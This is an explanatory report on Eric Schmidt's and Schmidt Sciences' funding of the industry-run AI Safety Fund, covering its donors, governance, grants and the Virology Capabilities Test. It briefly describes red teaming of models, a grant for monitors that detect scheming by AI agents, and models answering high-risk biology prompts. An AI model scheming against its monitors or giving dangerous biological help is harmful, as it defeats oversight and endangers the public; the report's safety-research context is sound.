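# Eric Schmidt, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund

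## What is the AI Safety Fund, and why was it created?

The AI Safety Fund is a pool of about $12 million that pays for outside research into the risks of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic backers, including Eric Schmidt.

### Eric Schmidt and Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and is now an investor and philanthropist. He and his wife, Wendy Schmidt, used to support scientific research through Schmidt Futures, one of their philanthropic organisations. In 2024 they launched a charity, Schmidt Sciences, which they say grew out of the core science work done at Schmidt Futures over the previous five years. AI and advanced computing is one of its five areas of work.

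Some programmes and grantees moved from Schmidt Futures to the new charity, Schmidt Sciences, according to Schmidt Futures' *Our perspectives*. One was AI2050, a fellowship scheme for AI researchers. Schmidt Futures named the scheme's second group of senior fellows, while Schmidt Sciences awarded the 19 early-career fellowships of 2024, worth up to $300,000 each. Schmidt Sciences is legally a subsidiary of an older body, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt foundation), according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*.

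The handover explains why the AI Safety Fund's list of donors changed. In October 2023, Schmidt Sciences did not yet exist, and the companies credited Eric Schmidt by name. By April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* listed Schmidt Sciences in his place, and it has remained on the list since.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is the industry body behind the fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. According to Campus Technology (2023), its goals at the time included promoting safety research, working out good practice for developing advanced models and sharing knowledge with governments, academics and the public. The founders also wanted to support useful applications in fields such as health and the environment.

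That last goal is not among the three mandates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Those mandates are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. The fund falls under the second. The Forum focuses on severe dangers to the public, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

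The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and is funded by its members' fees. It says that it does not lobby. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The fund is about four times as large as the Forum's 2025 revenue.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. Under the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. Finally, it must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including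 third-party evaluations. A contribution to the AI Safety Fund would seem to count as such evidence, although Amazon and Meta do not appear among the fund's supporters.

Each of the six members has one seat on the Forum's board. The members' representatives in December 2025 were:

| Company | Board member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
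| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Most of the six work in policy or public affairs rather than research. Neither Schmidt nor any of the other philanthropic backers has a seat. The Forum once planned to bring in outsiders through a separate advisory board. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), its executive director, Chris Meserole, promised to announce the advisory board's members in 2024. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still referred to the advisory board in the future tense. The current version mentions only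 the board of company representatives.

### Frontier models, evaluations and red teaming

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The Forum uses a more exact test for membership. The model must be general-purpose, and it must outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, passed that test in October 2023 and would fail it today. The Forum deliberately included the 12-month allowance to admit companies whose models are close to the leading edge but not the very best.

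A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built with support from the fund. It has 322 expert-checked questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about problems in practical laboratory work on viruses. A high score suggests that a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, which is useful to a vaccine researcher and potentially to a person trying to make a weapon.

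Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful abilities, outputs or weaknesses. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" imitates an attacker. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to probe early versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, which came out the day before the fund's announcement, describes this exercise and three others. OpenAI reduced many of the risks that the specialists found, but acknowledged that some remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.

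Red teaming is open-ended, but it often leads to evaluations that can be run again on the next model. Over six months of 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get dangerous help out of its models, then turned the findings into quantitative tests. In its account of that work, Anthropic called red teaming "presently more art than science" and said it wanted a repeatable process so that people could compare models.

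A research fund could fill this gap and another that was less explicit in the Forum's brief. In all four exercises, a company that built or deployed the model also organised the testing and decided who took part (the other two exercises were Microsoft's, on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and Google DeepMind's, on its Gopher model).

### The announcement of 25 October 2023

The announcement of the fund also covered Meserole's appointment as the Forum's first executive director and the red-teaming brief. Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed an initiative on AI and emerging technology.

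The joint text, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), put the initial funding at "over $10 million", which was to come from the four companies and four philanthropic backers. The philanthropic backers were the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian billionaire who helped build Skype.

The companies gave no breakdown by donor, so the announcement does not reveal the size of Schmidt's share.

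One of the eight, the Packard Foundation, had not formally committed any money when the announcement went out, according to a footnote in OpenAI's copy, which says only that it "intends to provide support". The main text still lists Packard with the others and says that "together" their contributions came to over $10 million. It is unclear whether that total included the money Packard was expected to give. The Forum's own copy, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, omits the footnote, so its readers would have assumed that all eight contributions were settled. Packard did stay on the list of supporters.

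In OpenAI's copy, but not the Forum's, the companies also say they expect additional contributions from other partners. By December 2025 the Forum was calling the fund a $12 million initiative. It still listed only the original eight supporters, with Schmidt Sciences in place of Schmidt.

The companies argued that industry had driven rapid advances in AI capabilities over the previous year and that academic safety research now had to catch up. The fund would support independent researchers worldwide at universities, research institutes and startups. Its "primary focus" would be new model evaluations and red-teaming techniques for the potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier models. The companies hoped this work would raise safety standards and help industry, governments and civil society decide which controls they needed.

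The fund was therefore meant to pay mainly for ways of measuring danger. Making models safer was a more distant goal in October 2023, but it became more prominent within months. In his December review, Meserole mentioned "mitigation techniques" alongside evaluations, and in April 2024 the fund's managers listed three priorities for future open calls: identifying critical risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting protections in place.

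The April 2024 text also limited funding to research on deployed versions of frontier models, meaning models already in use. OpenAI's 41 specialists had worked with GPT-4 before its release, when their findings could still change the product. The fund's grantees would ordinarily start later, though their methods could help a company test its next model.

### The link to the White House commitments

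In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on managing the risks of AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), and included all four of the fund's corporate backers. One commitment was to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in the companies' AI systems. According to the text in the policy archive ETO AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, this was because some problems may persist even after a system's release.

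The Forum called the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment" because it gave people outside the companies money to evaluate and understand frontier systems.

The fund is connected to the commitment, but only loosely. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the commitment in more detail, specifying bounty systems, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or the inclusion of AI systems in a company's existing bug bounty programme. A bounty rewards someone for finding a particular flaw and reporting it to the company, whereas a research grant pays in advance for work that may not find one and mostly produces a method or a set of test questions. Better methods should help outsiders find more problems, so the fund could serve the commitment's purpose. It did not by itself give outsiders a place to send their findings or oblige companies to act on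 them. The Forum described a new disclosure process in the same announcement, but it was for frontier labs to share such discoveries.

### The plan for running the fund

Four of the eight backers build the models that grantees would test, which raises an obvious concern about independence. To address it, the companies handed the fund to an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. The institute worked on the fund with its affiliate, Meridian Prime (together, "Meridian"). An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would support Meridian.

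The announcement did not specify the committee's size, its balance of company and independent experts, or whether it would choose the grants or only comment on them. TechCrunch noted at the time, in a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that the Forum had not said who the experts were.

Later documents state the fund's independence more firmly. The April 2024 update describes Meridian as the fund's independent administrator. In a call for biosecurity research proposals, the AI Safety Fund (AISF) told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. It also required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. These sensible assurances rested partly on the administrator being separate from the companies. That separation ended in 2025, when the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that a financial crisis was forcing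 it to wind down and the Forum took over management of the fund.

### How the stated aims have changed

The companies introduced the fund in 2023 to promote research "in the field of AI safety". *AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum's current description of the fund, calls the field "AI safety and security research". It gives the fund's purposes as promoting responsible development of frontier models, minimising their risks to public safety and security, and enabling "standardized, third-party evaluations" of what they can do.

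The addition of security mostly changes the emphasis, since the 2023 announcement had already mentioned "safety and security standards" in passing. The addition also predates the change of administrator. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, from when Meridian still administered the fund, has the same phrase and describes the fund's mission as aligned with the Forum's mandate. In its wording, at least, the fund has followed the Forum, whose description of its own work referred in September 2024 to public benefits "related to AI safety" and now refers to safety and security.

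The wording on evaluations is more significant. In 2023 the companies promised new evaluations without saying who would eventually run them. The April 2024 update added the aim of "independent, standardized evaluations", and the current version specifies that third parties should run them. The early red-teaming exercises produced results that were hard to compare, and the companies controlled the testing. Standardised tests run by outsiders would address both problems. The companies would also have to be willing to let outsiders test their models before release, and research grants cannot buy that willingness.

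Red teaming was half of the fund's "primary focus" in 2023 but no longer appears in the general description. The Forum now intends to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent bottlenecks in safety and security.

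## How much did Schmidt give, and through which body?

The only payment from Schmidt's side to the AI Safety Fund in the public record is $1 million that the Schmidt foundation gave to Meridian Prime in 2023. The foundation was therefore the legal donor, although the Forum has credited Eric Schmidt and Schmidt Sciences.

### The payment to Meridian Prime

US private foundations must list their grants each year in a public tax return, Form 990-PF. Granted AI, a database that compiles these lists, records a $1 million grant from the Schmidt foundation to Meridian Prime in 2023. The stated purpose is "AI Safety Fund with the Frontier Model Forum".

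Cause IQ's profile of the recipient, *Meridian Prime*, lists the same amount and purpose, but this is probably not independent confirmation. At the time, Meridian Prime was filing only Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that does not list donors, so Cause IQ almost certainly also took the entry from the foundation's return.

Form 990-N helps to date the payment. It is for organisations that take in less than $50,000 a year, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. Meridian Prime filed one for its financial year ending in September 2023, so it could not have received a $1 million grant that year. The foundation's financial year ends in December, so the money most likely arrived between October and December 2023, close to the announcement of 25 October.

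The companies had some reason to credit Schmidt personally. He was the foundation's unpaid president and an unpaid director, according to ProPublica. Wendy Schmidt was also a director. A third director, Eric Braverman, left in August 2023, so the couple were the only listed directors still serving when the companies announced the fund.

They also supplied most of the foundation's money. The foundation received $233.7 million in contributions in 2023, which Granted AI attributes to the Schmidts, although $2 million came from the Mastercard Impact Fund. Schmidt therefore had a lot of influence over the $1 million, but he and his wife had already given that money away.

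Schmidt Sciences, which dates from 2024, might have made a later payment. If so, it should appear in the return of its parent foundation. The foundation's 2024 return lists Stuart Feldman, the president of Schmidt Sciences, among its officers and senior staff, which suggests that the two share one set of accounts.

### Did Schmidt pay more later?

The public evidence does not rule out a second payment. In 2024 the Schmidt foundation made 379 grants worth $244.1 million, according to Impala's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*. Granted AI shows only the 34 largest, which go down to about $1.3 million and do not include Meridian. A much bigger second gift in 2024 is therefore unlikely, but another $1 million gift is quite possible because it would fall below the cut-off.

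The most recent return on ProPublica covers 2024, so payments from 2025 onwards are an open question too.

The companies announced commitments in October 2023, and a donor can pay a commitment in instalments, so Schmidt may also have promised more than the foundation paid that year. The safest description of his side's contribution is "at least $1 million".

### How large was the gift?

The recorded $1 million is about 8% of the $12 million total the Forum reported in 2025. If the eight supporters had split that total equally, each would have given $1.5 million.

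According to ProPublica, the Schmidt foundation made $254.7 million in charitable disbursements in 2023, including spending on its own programmes as well as grants to others. The gift was about 0.4% of that sum and less than 0.1% of the $1.4 billion in assets the foundation held at the end of the year.

The grant to Meridian Prime looks larger beside the foundation's other individual grants. The median across the 700 grants up to 2023 in Granted AI is $200,000, a fifth of what Meridian Prime received. Still, some thirty grants in 2023 were bigger, including $1.5 million to an orthopaedic data laboratory at a New York hospital and the same amount to a project on carbon-negative rice growing in India.

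The year's biggest grant, $15.8 million, went to Convergent Research, which sets up "focused research organisations" to fill gaps it sees in scientific research and development. Convergent Research had been one of the foundation's own programmes, and its chief executive, Adam Marblestone, appears among the foundation's officers in the returns for 2021 and 2022. FutureHouse, an institute that uses machine learning to speed up biological research, received $9.2 million.

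The foundation gave far more that year to new scientific institutions, including ones that use AI, than to the AI Safety Fund's attempt to measure AI's dangers. For every dollar it gave the fund, it gave almost $16 to Convergent Research and more than $9 to FutureHouse. The comparison is a little unfair, since those grants supported whole organisations and the fund had seven other supporters. It also leaves out Schmidt's separate programmes on AI safety.

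### What did the other supporters give?

Two of the other seven supporters have payments on record, both the same size as Schmidt's. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists $1 million to the Meridian Institute for the fund, about 1.5% of the $66.4 million announced that day. The McGovern and Schmidt foundations have similar assets, but McGovern gives away much less each year, so the $1 million was almost four times as large a share of its annual giving as it was of Schmidt's.

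The other payment came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Form 990*, the tax return of its nonprofit, lists $1 million to Meridian Prime in 2024 for the "AI Safety Fund". As with Schmidt, the name in the announcement doesn't show which body paid. It was the charity at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure, now called the OpenAI Foundation, not the business that sells its products. The payment was the charity's largest grant of the year and about 13% of the $7.6 million it gave away.

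| Supporter | Body that paid | Recipient | Amount on record | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, later Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt foundation | Meridian Prime | $1 million | 2023 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Meridian Institute | $1 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit | Meridian Prime | $1 million | 2024 |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

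The Forum has not published a figure for any of the five supporters in the last row. The companies announced more than $10 million in initial funding, and eight commitments of $1 million would have totaled only $8 million, so at least one supporter must have committed more than $1 million. The three recorded payments make up a quarter of the $12 million. If those three donors gave nothing else, the other five gave an average of about $1.8 million.

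The same donors may have made further payments, though. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists OpenAI among Meridian Prime's funders in 2025. That could be a second payment, or the 2024 one recorded under a later date.

Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes, gave Meridian Prime $1 million, according to Cause IQ. The grant is described as "General Support", so Meridian Prime could decide how to spend it. Founders Pledge is not among the fund's eight supporters, and nothing ties its grant to the fund. Some of the money may have paid for staff who worked on the fund, but including it in the fund's total would be a guess.

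For the same reason, Meridian Prime's accounts cannot be treated as the fund's. Its revenue reached $13.1 million in the 2024 filing year, according to a summary that Impala generated with ChatGPT. A jump from under $50,000 is what one would expect if most of the fund's $12 million arrived at once, but Meridian Prime also had other work and other funders, including the Rockefeller Foundation.

### The overlap with FutureHouse

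FutureHouse receives money from the Schmidt foundation, and it later won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which the foundation had helped pay for. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists FutureHouse among 11 new recipients, for a project on benchmarks for "responsible innovation" in AI-driven experimental design.

By then the Schmidt foundation had given FutureHouse $10 million for its "AI Scientist" programme, on top of the $9.2 million from 2023. The Forum did not mention this connection when it announced the grant.

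The overlap is a reason to ask how the fund handled conflicts of interest, but it is weak evidence of favouritism. The 11 recipients shared a little over $5.2 million, or about $475,000 each on average. If FutureHouse received the average amount, and 8% of the fund was Schmidt's, then about $40,000 of the grant was Schmidt money. The foundation was already supporting FutureHouse with $19.2 million, so it had no need to send money through the fund.

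The California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto are also on the list of 11, and both received millions from the Schmidt foundation in 2023, Caltech for climate modelling and Toronto for a scheme that brings AI to postdoctoral researchers in the sciences. According to Granted AI, the foundation has supported 518 organisations. With that many grantees in science and AI, it will share some with almost any other fund in the field.

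FutureHouse is still more closely connected to Schmidt than the two universities are, because his money is a small part of what a large university spends, while $19.2 million over two years is a lot for a young institute. The Forum says the winning projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but it has not said who the reviewers were or whether any had links to the fund's supporters.

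### What say did the gift buy?

It is unknown whether Schmidt had a representative on the advisory committee, the obvious place for a donor to have influence, because neither the 2023 announcement nor the April 2024 update names any members. The committee had places for people with grantmaking experience, and someone from Schmidt's organisations could have filled one, as could someone from the McGovern or Packard foundations.

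The April 2024 text gives the committee one specific, modest task, which is to advise on further opportunities for grantees to share their work. If the committee also helped choose the grants, a seat on it would have mattered more than the size of Schmidt's contribution.

Schmidt's 8% share of the money would not by itself have given him control, and the fund would have survived if he had withdrawn. But a donor of his standing may have private influence that tax returns don't show.

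His reasons for giving are also unclear. The 2023 announcement quotes Meserole, the Forum's new director, but none of the donors. The foundation's grant list gives only the fund's name as the purpose. McGovern was more specific. Its grant list gives the purpose as "advancing responsible development of frontier models", and the accompanying announcement includes the fund in more than $12 million of support for policy and research on safe and responsible AI.

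The Schmidts came closest to an explanation three weeks before the fund's launch, when they announced changes at Schmidt Futures. In *An Update From our Founders*, Schmidt and Schmidt (2023) promised more focused organisations to support science and "the thoughtful development of technology". Research on the dangers of frontier models fits that phrase, but so would most of the foundation's other technology grants that year.

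## How was the money awarded, and what did it produce?

The AI Safety Fund has awarded about $9.2 million through 23 grants in two rounds. The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI companies now use on their new models.

### From call to grant

Meridian awarded the first round of grants by invitation. In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published Meridian's statement that the money would go to "solicited grantees" working on new ways to evaluate frontier models. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. Meridian planned to name them in July, but the next update the Forum lists on the grants is from November 2024.

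The second round was an open competition. The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for work lasting up to a year. University labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply from 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Meridian expected to fund eight to ten projects across cybersecurity and biosecurity.

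In cybersecurity, Meridian wanted tests of whether frontier models could find and exploit new software vulnerabilities, automate complicated attacks or adapt existing attack code. It wanted psychologists and behavioural scientists to help test models on attacks that manipulate people, such as phishing. It also wanted forecasts of how AI would change the cost and number of attacks.

The companion AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity had the same terms. Much of it concerned measuring danger, such as how far a model could act as a research assistant to someone with bad intentions. It also offered money for removing hazardous knowledge from models and for building safeguards that still work after users modify a model they have downloaded.

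Reviewers judged proposals on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for peer review, the team's technical record, ethics, equity and open access to the results. Neither call gives their relative weight. Applicants without a track record could win a grant if their project was well defined, preferably with named experts to advise them. All applicants had to confirm in advance that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement.

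The calls don't name the reviewers either. Both have a page header left over from a May 2024 draft of "terms of reference" for technical review, so Meridian had apparently been planning a formal review stage for at least six months.

### What an uplift study measures

Several of the projects Meridian wanted were "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task alone with how well they do it with an AI system's help. If 10 out of 50 people succeed alone and 20 out of 50 succeed with the AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

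If the people without AI have no help at all, the AI gets credit for everything they could have found with a search engine. The cybersecurity call therefore asked for robust comparisons with other tools, internet access or expert coaching. It also asked for participants who represented the relevant backgrounds and skills, since a result from professional hackers provides little evidence about beginners.

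The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*, describes a study of this kind that the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure at biosafety level 2, the level for moderately hazardous organisms. One group would have a leading AI model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide when to release them.

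This design addresses the real question more directly than a written test does, because it measures what people manage to do in the lab. But it is much harder to fund with a one-year grant of at most $600,000.

### Who won, and how much money is left

The fund received more than 100 proposals and chose 11, so at most about one in nine succeeded. The Forum made the awards in November 2025 and announced them on 11 December, almost 11 months after the deadline. The Frontier Model Forum listed these winners:

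| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to their internal workings |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
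| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer |
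| University of Toronto | Sanctioning among AI agents |

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had already completed projects for the fund, so the 23 grants went to at most 21 organisations. The list covers more than the two calls above because the fund had also issued calls on AI agents and synthetic content.

The average grant rose by about 40% between the rounds:

| | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
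|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | $4 million | $5.2 million | $9.2 million |
| Average | $333,000 | $473,000 | $400,000 |

That leaves about $2.8 million of the $12 million, before administrative costs. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has published those costs, so the amount still available for research may be much smaller.

In the opening letter of its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum puts the amount "allocated" through its partnership with the fund at more than $10 million, at least $800,000 above the likely total of the two rounds. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, may have been repeating the fund's usual description as an initiative of over $10 million. Or he may have included other spending, possibly the laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, since the report also mentions "direct funding to grantees" alongside the fund. The Forum does not explain the difference.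 If some of the fund's own money went to that study, less than $2.8 million remains.

The Forum appears to have made no awards from the fund in 2026. Its *Publications* list, which has entries up to July 2026, includes none, and the Forum's page about the fund still mentions only two rounds. The page gives no date or application process for the remaining money.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

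SecureBio's test has 322 questions on topics such as isolating viruses and growing them in cell cultures, but it excludes openly hazardous material.

In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who marked statements at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

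This helps explain why the experts' scores look low. In the original study, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. It outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each one on the questions that expert had answered.

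SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC collaborated on the study, Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The fund therefore supported the test but doesn't deserve sole credit for it. The size of SecureBio's grant is not public.

Scores have continued to rise since then:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
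| Human experts, own specialities | Original study | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | June 2026 | About 54% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio reported that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier singled out the virology test as one where models were not yet close to the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached near-maximum scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A score of 54% leaves room for improvement, but the test can no longer show how far the best models fall short of expert level, because they have passed that level.

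Companies use the test in different ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document released with the model, describes it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. OpenAI has let SecureBio run it on unreleased models. For the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off its filters for dangerous biological questions and SecureBio kept control of the methods, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The fund initially limited grants to research on deployed models, but outsiders now use the tool this grant produced to test models before deployment.

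Developers outside the Forum use it too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions without images in a revised 279-question version, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Reflection's Beam model scored 52%, against 21.1% for experts, and the best of the 13 models in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. All 13 are open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where a company can't filter dangerous questions as it can on its own service.

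A high score does not mean that a model could help a beginner make a weapon. As Reflection AI notes, the test does not measure whether a model would give harmful help, whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory, or how much the model improves a user's performance. Researchers run uplift studies because of those gaps. The test's clearest contribution is as a common yardstick. SecureBio has since modelled two more tests on it, one on molecular biology and one on particularly dangerous human pathogens.

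### Other projects

Nemesys Insights built a framework for testing models on threats from bacteria, with about 1,000 prompts arranged by the stages of a possible attack. In June 2025, the Forum described it as complete but said the dataset and papers were awaiting a review for hazardous information. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the first paper, by Ackerman and colleagues, as published that December. In its annual report the same month, the Forum still described the dataset as forthcoming.

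The Toronto project is harder to judge. Its title closely matches the subject of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and Zhijing Jin, a co-author, works at the University of Toronto. In the study, seven copies of a language model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally.

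When all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it put into the pool. Each agent therefore earned the most by contributing nothing, although the group earned the most when everyone contributed everything. Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. Each token an agent spent on punishment took three from the target.

Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Reasoning models generally cooperated less, and all the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people had mostly punished. The finding is tentative because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers ran two of the reasoning models only once to limit costs.

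This work should not count as a result of the AI Safety Fund. It appeared in June 2025, five months before the awards, and its acknowledgements list several funders, including Schmidt Sciences through a separate grant, but not the fund. The study was probably groundwork for the Toronto project.

Morgan State's project is effectively an uplift study, since it compares people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum has not announced findings from it or from any other project in the second round. Projects that began when the Forum made the awards and used their full year would have ended only in November 2026, so the lack of announced findings is not yet a sign of failure.

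### The handover from Meridian

The Meridian Institute announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a decline in upcoming work and poor funding conditions for American nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and close by the end of September.

Proposals had come in by January, and applicants were still waiting for an answer when Meridian closed. The closure probably contributed to the long delay. It also leaves some doubt about who chose the winners, because Meridian ran the competition and may have completed much of the review, but the Forum made the awards.

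According to a surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, the Forum was chosen as the new manager because it would bring "unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to emerging safety priorities. The Forum's current page no longer describes the fund's administration as independent.

### Is the research independent of the companies?

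Since Meridian's departure, the companies' own trade body has managed a fund for research on their products. Companies in that position have little need to suppress unwelcome findings, because they can decline to fund research that might produce them, and nobody outside would know what they turned down. Grantees who hope for another grant or paid testing work also have a reason to soften their criticism.

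The Forum's defenders can point out that useful safety research depends on the companies' cooperation. SecureBio could examine GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters only because OpenAI allowed it. A manager that knows the labs well should also be better at spotting which tests the labs need. However, no public document shows the Forum arranging special access for the fund's grantees.

The grantees are outside organisations, and some have reported unfavourable results about their corporate partners' models. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. Nemesys Insights tested a model for Amazon, a member of the Forum, and Amazon published the result. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), the model directly answered 78 of 120 sensitive biology prompts, including 44 that experts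 had said it should definitely not answer. Neither assessment appears to have used the fund's money, so they are evidence more about the grantees' character than about the fund's management.

Open publication is a partial safeguard. The 2024 calls favoured open licences and allowed restrictions where release might cause harm. That exception is sensible for biology, but it means outsiders cannot always tell whether a result is unpublished because it is dangerous or embarrassing.

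On balance, the objection is stronger against the choice of projects than against the findings, and it has grown stronger since 2025. The Forum could answer much of it by naming the reviewers and publishing the conflict-of-interest rules for the remaining money.

### Is the fund too small?

The fund is tiny compared with what companies spend building models. Reflection AI, which is much smaller than the Forum's members, used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training. That is roughly 7 million chip-hours, which would cost more than the $12 million fund at more than about $1.70 per chip-hour.

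Other funders of safety research also have more to spend. The Alignment Project, a British-led coalition, has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists a June 2025 grant of $3.39 million, almost two-thirds the size of the AI Safety Fund's second round, to the University of California, Berkeley for a benchmark of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

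The virology test is the best reply, because writing a good set of questions costs far less than training a model, and every company can then use the questions. If SecureBio received about the first round's average of $333,000, the fund got excellent value. This reasoning doesn't apply to large uplift studies, which need many participants and have to be repeated as models improve.

The fund's slowness may have hurt it more than its size did. OpenAI's o1, released while applicants were writing their proposals, scored 35% on the virology test. By the month of the awards, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 48%. Researchers who had planned their work around o1 would have started it after Opus 4.5 was released.

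## How does the gift fit Schmidt's other dealings with frontier labs?

Since 2023 Schmidt or his charity has backed at least five other rounds of AI safety grants, and frontier labs contributed money, model access or both to all of them. He also reportedly owns a stake in Anthropic, one of the AI Safety Fund's corporate backers, worth thousands of times the $1 million that his foundation is known to have given the fund.

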